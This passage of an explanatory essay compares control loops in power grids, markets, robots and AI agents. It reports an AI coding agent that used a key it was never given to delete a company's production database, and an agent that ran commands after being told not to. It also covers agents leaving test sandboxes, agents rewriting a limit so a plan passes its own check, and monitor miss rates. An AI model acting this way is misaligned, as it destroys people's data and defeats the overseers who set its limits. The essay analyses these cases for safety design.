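| Price band on one share or fund | The price reaches the edge of a band around its recent average | Trades outside the band are impossible; after 15 seconds at the edge, trading pauses for at least five minutes |
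| Overnight pause in share-index futures | The price moves 3.5% within an hour | Trading pauses for two minutes |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide closure | The S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading stops for the day |

The futures figures come from CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*, and the market-wide thresholds from Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers*. Market-wide halts date from the crash of October 1987, but the stock exchange IEX notes that they had stopped trading only once before 2020. They did not stop it during the Flash Crash because the thresholds were higher then. The present 7% threshold would have stopped trading that afternoon.

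Price bands replaced a simpler safeguard from 2010, which paused trading in a share after its price moved 10% in five minutes. A band prevents extreme trades, and if buyers return within seconds, the price can recover without a pause. The market-wide halt lasts long enough for people to read the news, call each other and reconsider their programs' settings. The five-second pause during the 2010 Flash Crash helped only because computers were ready to buy again.

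### When the halts caused trouble

On 24 August 2015, after sharp falls in China, American markets opened far below the previous day's prices. Safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange delayed trading in many shares. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half of the shares underlying ETFs started trading late. The funds were already trading, so dealers had to price them without knowing what their holdings were worth. Many funds plunged, and the price bands paused trading 1,278 times that morning. Of these pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, about three each.

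A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They can't do this when trading in either one is halted, so a halt intended to calm trading in the shares cut the funds off from their usual buyers. Grid inertia doesn't have this drawback because it slows changes in frequency across the whole grid at once.

The delayed openings were only part of the cause. A large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, although those shares had opened on time, and 80% of exchange-traded products had no trading pause. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses came after trading surged while buyers and sellers withdrew, the same combination as in 2010. Funds that normally moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to be paused.

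The pandemic triggered market-wide halts four times in March 2020, which was their first real test. The MWCB Working Group, an industry committee on market-wide circuit breakers, concluded that the halts had worked as intended. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, found that selling pressure eased after trading resumed. It also found that traders became less aggressive just before a halt, which is evidence against the fear that people rush to sell before trading stops. Both bodies represent firms that help run the system.

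*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results. Immediately after the halts, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, but trading volume rose and buyers returned to the worst-hit shares. The paper concludes that the halts were helpful overall. In a theoretical model described by MIT Sloan, the mere existence of a circuit breaker generally lowers share prices. The 2020 evidence suggests that halts can give people useful time during a real crisis. It is less relevant to a crash like that of 2010, when there was no comparable news to digest and the main problem was a shortage of buyers.

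The thresholds also have a weakness at the start of the day, because they are measured from the previous close. If the market opens 6.5% down, a further fall of about 0.5% stops trading. Optiver, a trading firm, proposes measuring from the opening price instead. This would prevent a halt minutes after the opening, but would also allow a larger total fall before the first halt.

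## AI agents: whether fast actions have bounded consequences

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools that change the world outside it, such as tools for editing files, querying a database or sending email. An early stop would have prevented most of Knight Capital's loss, but an agent can do all its damage in a single action, and stopping it afterwards achieves nothing. People can safely let an agent run at its own speed if it has bounded consequence, meaning it can do only limited, recoverable harm within the intervention time. Whether an agent has this property depends largely on the software around the model.

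### Four nested loops

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some of this text is requests to use tools. Ordinary software called the harness carries out each request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of agent research, treats the model, the harness, the environment and whoever delegates the work as one system, because changing the harness can change the results even when the model stays the same. The times in the table are approximate.

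| Loop | What it takes in | What it produces | Who or what commands it | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | The text so far | One more token | The model's training and its input | Hundredths of a second |
| Tool call | The result of the last call | The next call | The model's current plan | Seconds to minutes |
| Task | Test results, files, the model's notes | A plan, and a decision that the work is finished | A user or another agent | Minutes to days |
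| Standing goal | Reports, bills, complaints | Instructions, permissions, budgets | The organisation that runs the agent | Weeks to months |

The token loop is a control loop only in a loose sense, since it measures nothing outside the model. It is still getting faster, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast. At the slow end, the same announcement reports that the model took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

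These speeds are far enough apart by the rule of thumb for nested loops. A tool call takes perhaps a hundred times as long as a token, and a long task can contain hundreds of calls. But the layers are less independent than an airliner's. The same model usually runs the three fastest loops, so if it misunderstands the task, the mistake carries over into its tool calls. Its setpoints and limits are also mostly text. The user's request, a company rule against deleting things and an error message from a server all reach the model as the same kind of input. A written rule influences the model's output but doesn't strictly limit it, whereas the pitch limit on an A320 is a separate calculation that the selected altitude can't change.

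### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 it kept its data with Railway, a cloud company, and used the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder describes what happened on 24 April in a post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

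The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. This required an access key, a password that lets one program command another, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task.

PocketOS had created that key to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's account. The agent used the key to send Railway one command, which deleted the production volume, including the live data and the backups stored there. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

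When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation fits the events, but the model wrote it afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what produced the command. The agent also quoted an instruction not to run destructive commands in Git, a system for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a disk is not a Git command, but the rule's purpose plainly covers it.

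Railway's own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) agrees about the command and the key. It adds that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, while deletions through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway already offered keys confined to one project or environment, and a key confined to staging could not have deleted the production volume, so Crane's complaint that every Railway key was all-powerful was an overstatement. But Abdelwahab admits that the site didn't make the right choice obvious. The ordinary keys on Railway's list also restrict where a user can act, not which types of action they can take, so PocketOS could not simply have chosen one that only changed domains.

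### How the data came back

Reports disagree about whether PocketOS recovered its data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a computer-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Both details match Crane's first post, which he wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

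By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. The rental firms could use the software again, but it held no bookings made since the backup, and on Saturday morning people were arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

On Sunday Crane wrote that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had restored the data within 30 minutes. Cooper confirmed this to ABC News (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The 30 minutes began when the two men made contact, not at the deletion, so PocketOS was without its full data for about two days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post by Crane, dated 27 April, that also says Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer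 got all of it back.

Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for all its customers, even those who have not set up their own backups. According to Abdelwahab, the agent's command made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway's statements imply that the restored data came from the disaster backups.

PocketOS could not have counted on this. Another customer had lost a volume through the same command on 13 April and asked whether any snapshot survived. A Railway employee replied in the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

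### A bound on harm

A rough bound, devised for this comparison and not taken from any published work, helps to show how PocketOS differed from the earlier cases:

harm ≤ J + r(T_d + T_i)

J is the largest loss a single step can cause, and r is the fastest rate at which further loss can build up. T_d is the time needed to detect the fault and T_i is the time needed to stop it, so their sum is the intervention time. The bound allows for only one large step, so if an agent can take n such steps before anyone stops it, the first term becomes nJ.

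Suppose a generator's controls fail and its output rises by 20 MW a minute when it should be steady. Operators notice after two minutes and stop it a minute later. The output climbs without jumping, so J is zero, and the error is at most

20 × (2 + 1) = 60 MW

The eight generators in the British example together respond with 2,000 MW per hertz, so they would cover this error with a frequency change of only 0.03 Hz.

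At PocketOS, J was the whole database. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but even revoking the key one second after the agent used it would have been too late, because a faster reaction reduces only the second term.

Backups and delays can reduce J. If a company's newest safe copy has age A and it records new data at a steady rate w, deleting the live database loses wA of data. PocketOS's newest safe copy was three months old, so it stood to lose three months of bookings. An hourly copy kept elsewhere would have reduced the loss about two thousandfold.

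Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface. A wrongful deletion now becomes permanent only if intervention takes longer than 48 hours, and Crane's ten minutes would have been about 0.3% of that.

The bound leaves out harm that continues after the fault stops, such as the rental firms' trouble on Saturday. It is also useful only if the intervention time is known, and that time can be long for an agent. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes a test in which an agent spent 34 hours acting on a software project that belonged to outsiders.

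### What limits a generator and what limits a program

Physical plants have some built-in bounds. A 500 MW generator can't supply 5,000 MW, whatever its controller commands, and inertia slows the fall in a grid's frequency. The set of actuators a controller can move is also fixed. MCAS could move only the stabiliser, and no software fault would have let it move the rudder.

The agent at PocketOS gained a new actuator partway through its task when it found the key. Its control authority depended on what other people had left in files on the same computer, and nobody had worked out how much authority that gave it. The British grid operator, by contrast, knew the largest single loss it had to cover.

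Software also lacks inertia, so one command can delete a million records as easily as ten. A program can copy a mistaken change to a thousand servers. Once a password has leaked, nobody can be sure of finding every copy. A company that emails its customers by mistake can apologise, but it can't reliably recall the message.

The contrast has exceptions in both directions. Physical plants can also change abruptly, as when Hornsea wind farm lost 737 MW in about a tenth of a second. Much physical damage is permanent, whereas PocketOS got its data back. Zhu and Cai similarly point out that people can't always reset the effects of robots and laboratory equipment. They also suggest that an agent running only approved laboratory procedures behind interlocks may deserve more trust than one with unrestricted network access and credentials, even though laboratory work seems more dangerous.

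### Limits that software makes cheap

Copying spreads mistakes, but it also makes backups cheap. A company can keep a copy of its database exactly as it was an hour ago, which no one can do with an airliner. Engineers designing the software around an agent can choose limits that would be expensive or impossible in a power station.

| Safeguard | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Confines the agent to certain files, networks and machines | It has a hole, or someone leaves a powerful key inside |
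| Scoped permission | Restricts what a key can do, which limits J | The agent finds a broader key |
| Snapshot | Limits J to the work done since the last copy | The copy is on the disk that the agent deletes |
| Delayed deletion | Makes a deletion reversible for a time | Another command bypasses the delay |
| Spending cap | Limits the total cost, however long nobody notices | It applies to each purchase and not to the total |

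PocketOS had the failures listed for permissions, snapshots and delayed deletion, all on one afternoon.

A spending cap works on the second term of the bound. Suppose an agent mistakenly rents 100 servers at £2 an hour each on a Friday evening, and nobody notices for 60 hours. The bill is 100 × £2 × 60 = £12,000. With a total cap of £500, the servers stop after two and a half hours, even if nobody has noticed the mistake. A cap on each purchase would have allowed the whole bill, just as a limit on each MCAS command did not limit the stabiliser's total movement.

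Delayed deletion is simple to implement. As Abdelwahab explains elsewhere, Railway's software calculates a deletion time, marks the volume and waits until then to delete it. Abdelwahab summarises the company's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". This applies timescale separation to individual actions. The agent can still edit and test code at full speed, and only the action a person might need to reverse has to wait.

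Railway's other protections include staged changes, which take effect only after someone has reviewed them, and short-lived keys that cover only chosen projects. An agent can misuse a permitted tool, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that an agent with a fixed set of tools can't "go rogue". A delay on deleting volumes also doesn't protect the data inside them. An agent with the database password could empty every table and leave the volume in place, and the company would then need a snapshot to restore the data.

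### Asking a person first

Many harnesses can show a permission prompt before a risky call and wait for a person to approve it. This puts the person inside the tool-call loop. If a task produces 200 prompts and each takes 20 seconds to read properly, reading them takes more than an hour. Someone who wants the agent's speed has a strong reason to read less carefully or to turn the prompts off.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that they were careless. If one request in 200 is harmful, a careful user who refuses 90% of the harmful requests and approves everything else would approve 99.55% of requests, compared with 100% for a user who approves everything without reading. To tell these users apart, a researcher would have to know which requests were harmful.

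Many users turn approval prompts off. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening, much as Sheridan's supervisors do. That can work well for a mistake that builds up over many calls, but an interruption can't undo a single call with a large J.

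Another option is to have a second model judge the risky calls. Anthropic introduced such a mode for Claude Code in March. In the company's own tests, it blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Such a checker is a reasonable safeguard for actions that a snapshot can reverse, but it isn't enough by itself for an action that could destroy a company's database.

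Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had turned on automatic approval. His post describes an earlier failure in Cursor's "Plan Mode", which is meant to keep an agent from changing anything until the user approves. A user typed an instruction not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged it and then ran more commands. According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team attributed the failure to a bug in how the software enforced the mode. Crane concludes that the systems that carry out commands have to enforce such restrictions, because text in a prompt is only advice.

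### Whether agents stay inside

The agent at PocketOS used a key that nobody had given it for the task. Anthropic tests its models for similar behaviour in a deliberately weakened sandbox. In these tests, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%, and Opus 5.5, another recent model, did so in 3.3% (Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

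This is a large improvement, but agents do many tasks. If each scenario were an independent trial, Mythos 5 would probably go outside at least once in two scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 would reach even odds after about 22. Ordinary tasks presumably offer such an opportunity much less often than a test designed around it, so these figures don't estimate how often it happens in real use. The test may also make Mythos 5.2 look better than it is, because the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

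Sandboxes can also have unintended holes. Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1, an intermediate version, exploit a vulnerability to read files outside its sandbox. The company rated the incident low in severity.

A lower rate makes harm less frequent but does not make any one incident less severe. If the key at PocketOS had worked only for web domains, an agent that misused it could have broken some web addresses, and Crane could have corrected them. A model that goes outside its sandbox in 39% of scenarios but finds only harmless keys may do less damage than one that does so in 3.1% and finds a key that gives access to everything.

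### Five levels of authority

Sandboxes and permissions limit what an agent can access. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) consider instead what an agent may change about its own way of working while it controls a plant. They call this agency and distinguish it from autonomy. An autopilot that holds an altitude by fixed rules is autonomous because it needs no help, but it has no agency because it can't change the rules.

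| Level | What the agent may change while running | Example | Design rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A controller with fixed settings | Ordinary design methods |
| 2 | Its settings and memory | Adjusting how hard it reacts as it learns | Limit how fast the settings change |
| 3 | Which available tool or strategy it uses | Calling a route planner when errors grow | Stay with each choice for a minimum time |
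| 4 | How its components connect | Adding a separate estimator and planner | Limit how often it rearranges them |
| 5 | Its goals and its own design | Replacing the objective it was working towards | Keep all the changes within one stability budget |

The rule for level 3 follows from a short calculation. Suppose a measure of the plant's error shrinks at rate γ while the agent keeps to one strategy, and each switch can multiply that measure by up to ν. If the agent switches every τ seconds, the measure after each round is at most νe^(−γτ) times what it was before. The error therefore dies away if

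τ > ln ν / γ

Learning and delay both use up some of γ. If learning takes a and delay takes d, the condition becomes

τ > ln ν / (γ − a − d)

With ν = 2 and γ = 1 per second, the agent has to keep each strategy for at least 0.7 seconds. If learning uses up 0.5 of γ, the minimum rises to 1.4 seconds, and if delay uses another 0.3, it rises to 3.5 seconds. Once learning and delay together use up all of γ, no waiting time is long enough to guarantee stability. An agent with a longer delay must therefore switch strategies less often. Eslami and Yu tested the basic rule in a simulation of two strategies that were each stable alone. The formula required 1.30 seconds between switches, and the simulated system remained stable down to about 1.2.

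At level 5, changes to goals and to the connections between components draw on the same budget. If separate agents control these changes, no single agent can check the whole condition, so Eslami and Yu conclude that the agents need a shared budget or a supervisor.

The condition is sufficient but conservative, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that its quantities may be hard to estimate for a language model. They also leave out errors in interpreting language. Their analysis assumes that designers fix the agent's tools and limits before it starts. That assumption failed at PocketOS when the agent found the key. A minimum time between switches also does not limit what one action can do. Even if the agent had waited an hour before each change of strategy, it could still have deleted the database with one call.

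## AI in the slow loops: grid control rooms and robots

The agent at PocketOS did its damage in nine seconds. Grid operators are bringing AI into much slower work, such as deciding which generators can shut down for repairs tomorrow and how much each power station should produce this afternoon. Until now, people have made most of these decisions.

### What the software does today

The California ISO runs most of California's grid and oversees reliability in much of the western United States. Every day it receives more than 500 new requests to take generators out of service and about 200 for transmission equipment, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. California ISO's *2025 Year in Review* says it began testing language models on this job in 2025 with the software company OATI. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by OATI's Khuhro, reports that the system is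 now in regular use. Each night its agents review more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, comparing them with past outages and flagging anything unusual. Other agents monitor critical outages and answer questions about operating procedures, with citations, but staff make the final decisions.

Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes the main benefit as finding the few relevant documents among hundreds, rather than making predictions. This still changes the analysts' job. The agents handle about one request a second, while an analyst with 40 hours for 700 requests has 3.4 minutes for each. Analysts save little time if they still study every request, but if they study only the flagged ones, the software determines which requests a person examines. Khuhro, whose company sells the system, gives no figure for how often it misses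 a problem.

ERCOT, the main grid operator in Texas, was more cautious in its 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. It was using machine learning to forecast how much charge batteries would hold and how much power large flexible customers would use. It listed language models that advise operators in an emergency, for instance on when to cut off customers, only as a possible use. A 2024 NERC white paper similarly treated AI in real-time operations as an aid to operators. ERCOT also mentions that some errors in the data behind its market prices could go unnoticed for over six months, even though there was time to catch them, and it was developing a machine-learning tool to find them.

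Chinese companies have gone further. In July 2025, hours after a typhoon came ashore, a dispatcher in Jiaxing used an AI "virtual chief dispatcher" to help deal with a tripped line, according to China Daily (2025). In June 2026, a dispatch agent in nearby Xinchang County responded to a surge of solar power by ordering hydropower units to stop and changing how five local lines operated. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes the response as instant and mentions no human approval. This was a pilot on a local network. A Chinese specialist quoted in Eco-Business' *How far can AI improve China's power grid?* says AI mostly assists with decisions because the country puts reliability first.

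AI is also entering planning, the slowest layer. China Southern Power Grid (2026) demonstrated an agent that drafts a plan for a local network, including a risk assessment, in ten minutes. In the United States, the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding similar work. PNNL (2026), a federal laboratory, leads a project on decisions in planning and running the grid. Brookhaven Lab leads a $14 million project to build a grid model that should run a billion simulations of new demand in a day, according to ExecutiveGov.

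### An agent that poses the problem

Nearly all of these tools solve problems that a person has set. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting an agent set the problems. Dispatchers use optimisation software to find the cheapest safe output for each power station, but they have to specify the problem it solves. A dispatcher chooses the goal, gathers evidence about weather and equipment, decides what to do when no solution exists, and turns the answer into switching orders in a safe sequence. Renewable power makes this work more frequent, and the number of licensed dispatchers can't grow as fast.

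In A-CPES the agent takes over that whole cycle. The agent calls the dispatch software, so the agent is the outer loop and the software is the inner one. A third ring surrounds both, made up of rules about who may authorise which actions and who is accountable for them. Zhang and colleagues think this ring is the unfinished part. Grid rules authorise single actions, such as opening a particular switch, while an agent receives a goal and works out the actions itself.

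They keep the agent out of protection and primary frequency control, which work in milliseconds to seconds. Engineers can test a relay before installing it because it responds the same way every time. An agent's response depends on what it has just read, what it remembers and which tools it has, and in a fast loop that variability is only a drawback. They consider the agent useful over minutes to days, where a decision needs information from many sources.

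The proposal is a framework that nobody has tried on a working grid. Its least convincing claim is that utilities can't adopt the cycle in parts because each step is useless without the others. California's agents search, compare and report but don't issue switching orders or negotiate with power companies, and the operator still found them worth using every night. A utility can therefore start with part of the cycle, which also gives it a chance to learn how the software fails.

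### Five places for a person

Even when the agent runs the whole cycle, a person can control which outputs leave it. Zhang and colleagues describe five arrangements that differ in where the agent's output takes effect without going through a person first.

| Arrangement | Where the output takes effect | What the person does | Pace | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Nowhere | Has no outside action to approve | Any | |
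| Advisory | In the dispatch organisation | Approves the result of every cycle | Hours to days | Day-ahead plans, outage schedules |
| Approval | In models and plans | Checks selected steps | Minutes to hours | Rescheduling during the day |
| Envelope | In physical equipment | Sets bounds and steps in when the agent leaves them | Seconds to minutes | Voltage control, battery schedules |
| Negotiation | In contracts with other companies | Audits afterwards | The billing cycle | Selling the output of many small generators and batteries together |

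The choice among the advisory, approval and envelope arrangements depends on how much information from different layers the decision needs, how hard an error is to reverse, and how much time a person has to react. Rescheduling during the day, for example, happens every fifteen minutes. It needs a lot of information, the next cycle can correct some of the errors, and a person has a few minutes to react. Under the advisory arrangement, a dispatcher would have to understand and approve 32 complete plans in an eight-hour shift. The envelope arrangement would leave the agent to settle whose authority applies when no plan works. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose the approval arrangement, in which the dispatcher checks the important steps.

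The last row shows why speed is only one of the three criteria. An agent selling power may work slowly enough for a person to read every offer, but the person can't withdraw an offer once another company has accepted it. After that, the audit can only find the mistake and prevent the next one.

### When the problem has no solution

The failure that Zhang and colleagues treat as central begins with an infeasible problem, one that no plan can solve within the limits. Suppose a town needs 900 MW. It can import an amount m over a line rated at 600 MW and generate an amount g at a local plant of 250 MW:

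m + g = 900, with m ≤ 600 and g ≤ 250

The most the town can get is 850 MW, so the software reports that there is no solution. A dispatcher might cut off 50 MW of customers, pay a factory to shut down for the afternoon, or run the line above its rating for a while. An agent whose goal is to find a workable plan can instead change m ≤ 600 to m ≤ 650. The software then returns a plan that supplies the whole town, with m = 650 and g = 250.

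A later check compares the plan with the limits in the problem. The import and the limit are both 650 MW, so the plan passes. But the real line is still rated at 600 MW. The heat produced in a line rises with the square of the current, so at the same voltage the line now produces (650/600)², or about 1.17, times as much heat as at its rating. It may carry 650 MW safely for half an hour on a cold day, or it may sag into a tree.

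A simpler learned controller's errors are easier to detect because it can choose a bad value of m but can't change the limit, so a check against 600 MW finds the violation. An agent that rewrites the problem also changes the standard for judging its answer. It has used decision authority that nobody gave it, since choosing between overheating a line and cutting power to customers means deciding who bears the risk.

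Part of the remedy is to check every plan against the original limits, stored where the agent can't edit them. Khuhro says that agents can rerun the standard security analysis to confirm their own recommendations, but this is a safeguard only if the analysis uses those protected limits. When a problem is infeasible, every plan breaks at least one of the original constraints, so a strict checker would reject them all and leave the dispatcher without a plan.

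Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand which limits can be relaxed, by how much and in what order. Zhang and colleagues call for an approved set of relaxations and a check outside the agent that can veto the problem before the software solves it. American dispatch programs already do something similar with penalty prices for breaking certain limits. If overloading the line costs $2,000 per megawatt-hour and failing to supply a customer costs $9,000, the software will overload the line. That may be the wrong choice, but people made it in advance, and anyone can look up the two prices and dispute them.

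Experiments suggest that the failure occurs in practice. In *EngiAgent*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave language models 53 open-ended engineering problems. With an ordinary code-writing method, the models produced numerical answers to 33 of them, but only three answers met all the mandatory constraints. Altered data and modified constraints were among the typical causes. Zhou and colleagues then divided the work among several agents, including a verifier that forbids deleting or changing hard constraints, and the best of three models produced 40 feasible answers. The models were old by late 2026, so the improvement is more informative than the failure rate. But the verifier was also a language model, so it is a weaker barrier than a file of limits that no agent can change.

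An agent can also fail to notice that a problem is infeasible. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026), four language-model agents did well overall on three planning tasks. But they struggled to work out how to search for the most critical lines, and missed one whose failure would have left the grid with no feasible way to supply everyone. An experienced engineer would have treated that line's failure as a possible blackout and looked at it first.

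Other prototypes have done better on easier work. *AgentiGrid* (2026) reports 120 sessions with four different models in which the agent gave the simulator the right commands every time, on a task the paper calls relatively simple. A repair agent described in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) finds a fault in a simulated network, changes something and checks again until no limit is broken. In one example, it fixed high voltage after a line failure by lowering generators' setpoints. It can also remove violations by cutting customers' supply. A test that only counts remaining violations would score both fixes the same.

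Zhang and colleagues predict seven other failures, two of which are particularly hard to see from a control room. Agents working for different companies might promise the same 50 MW battery to two buyers, so that the grid's records list 100 MW of reserve when only 50 MW exists. An agent with a long memory might also develop working habits that nobody approved. Neither problem would set off an alarm until the operator needed the reserve or the habit turned out to be wrong.

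### Earning autonomy, and keeping it

A-CPES separates the person's position from how much freedom the agent has. It has six levels of autonomy, starting at A0, which means no agent.

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read approved sources | Complete labels showing where information came from; staff can replay what it did |
| A2 | Also pose approved kinds of problem and give advice | Staff can explain why they accepted or rejected its advice |
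| A3 | Also propose approved relaxations, but not carry them out | In rare conditions, its choices reflect what matters physically |
| A4 | Also act within set bounds and make a limited number of commitments | It stays within limits at every step, not only at the end, and makes no conflicting commitments |
| A5 | Use all of these powers under supervision | Staff have taken over successfully in drills across rare conditions |

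Zhang and colleagues want engineers to treat the level like the setting on a protection relay and to test it again whenever the agent's memory or tools change. That would be demanding for some of the systems now in development. One Genesis Mission project, described by the SCI Institute at the University of Utah, will use three agents to manage the power that data centres draw, with a coordinator that retrains all three based on the results. Each retraining would require a new test under the A-CPES rule.

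They also say that the evidence must come from rare conditions, because an operator learns little from a thousand quiet days about how an agent behaves in a storm. This is sensible but difficult. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than 1% of emergencies, an operator needs about 299 independent emergencies without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. No grid has that many, so most of the evidence will have to come from simulators, and an agent that chooses the simulator can choose one that omits the relevant physics.

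At A4 and A5 the operator also has to regularly run drills without the agent and measure whether the staff on duty can take over at the pace the work requires. Dispatchers lose practice while the agent runs smoothly, as pilots do on autopilot, and the agent's performance figures wouldn't show it. Control rooms already rehearse equipment failures, so the drills would fit an existing routine. They should probably be unannounced, because pilots handled emergencies much worse when they didn't expect them.

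If an operator bought the agent because the work had outgrown the number of dispatchers, staff who lose the agent will fall behind however well the drill has prepared them. The operator could employ enough people to manage without the agent, but then the agent would save little. Or it could plan for a slower and safer way of running the grid, for example by going back from fifteen-minute schedules to hourly ones. The longer blocks would make the imbalances larger, so the operator would have to hold more reserve in case the agent failed. A drill that measured only whether people could match the agent's speed would not test this second option.

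An operator who takes over also needs to know what the agent has just done. A-CPES would record the data the agent saw, the documents it retrieved and the exact version of the model, much as a fault recorder stores the currents and voltages around a short circuit. Without such records, an investigator looking into the overloaded line might find only a plan that had passed its checks. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), an expert says that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read or why it acted as it did. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that the state's regulators have begun auditing how utilities use AI because they see a risk in growing dependence on it.

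### Robots with two speeds

The slow layer of grid control still includes people, but researchers have begun to build hierarchies in which AI runs both the slow and fast layers. In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration for Real-Time Optimal Power Flow* (2026), a learned controller adjusts a simulated grid at every step, while a language model grades only some of the steps. Each grade applies until the next one arrives. People calibrate the system.

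Robot makers use the same division. Figure, an American humanoid robot company, introduced Helix in February 2025, and NVIDIA released GR00T N1 a month later. Each has a large model that interprets camera images and spoken or written instructions, and a smaller, faster one that moves the joints. In January 2026 Figure's Helix 02 added a third, still faster layer for balance.

| System | Layer | Updates per second | What it passes down |
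|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | Scene and language model | 7 to 9 | A list of numbers summarising what to do |
| | Movement model | 200 | Target positions for the hands, arms, head and torso |
| Helix 02 | Movement model | 200 | Target positions for every joint in the body |
| | Balance controller | 1,000 | Commands to the motors |
| GR00T N1 | Scene and language model | 10 | A set of learned features |
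| | Movement model | 120 | Motor actions, in blocks of 16 |

Adjacent layers differ in speed by a factor of 5 to about 25, roughly what the rule of thumb for nested loops recommends. But a loop's output rate can overstate how quickly it reacts. At 120 actions a second, a block of 16 lasts 0.13 seconds, so if a robot running GR00T finished each block before reading its sensors again, it would correct its course only 7.5 times a second.

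Balance shows why the bottom layer has to be so fast. Treat a standing robot as a stiff pole with its centre of mass at a height h of 0.9 metres. Left alone, a small lean grows at a rate of

√(g/h) = √(9.81 / 0.9) ≈ 3.3 per second

A standing humanoid's lean would grow by about 51% in one cycle of a scene model running eight times a second. In a thousandth of a second it grows by 0.3%, which leaves the controller plenty of time for small corrections. A person can't balance the robot from outside, and the usual emergency stop is a poor remedy because a standing humanoid falls over when its power is cut, whereas a factory arm stays still.

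In Helix's upper layers, the scene model sends the movement model numbers that have no units, because the two models learned them together in training. A pilot, by contrast, could in principle see that a cockpit setpoint of 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute. Figure also trained the two models with a deliberate time lag between their inputs, to match the delay they would have on the robot. This training makes the layers work well together, but a supervisor can't read the numbers or put a simple limit on them. Limits have to go further down, on physical quantities such as the speed of an arm or the force of a grip.

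The slow layer is also too fast for a person to join. A scene model might produce a new summary every 0.125 seconds, and a person needs about 0.2 seconds just to react. It counts as an outer loop only because the model beneath it runs faster. People can still choose the robot's tasks, the data it learns from and the limits on its motors at their own pace. During the work itself, someone might say "put away the groceries" and then leave the robot alone for several minutes. Another AI agent could send the same instruction without changing the speed of the loops below.

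## Should speed decide who holds authority? The cases compared

A robot can run both its fast and slow loops on AI models, so the engineering doesn't require a person in the slow loop. Giving AI the fast loops and people the slow ones is a choice about authority that needs to be justified. The table shows how well the outer loop controlled the inner one in each case discussed so far.

| Case | Fast loop | Who set its targets | What bounded it | Could the outer loop act in time? |
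|---|---|---|---|---|
| British grid, 2019 | Relays on small generators | Their owners, years before | Reserve for a loss of 1,000 MW | No |
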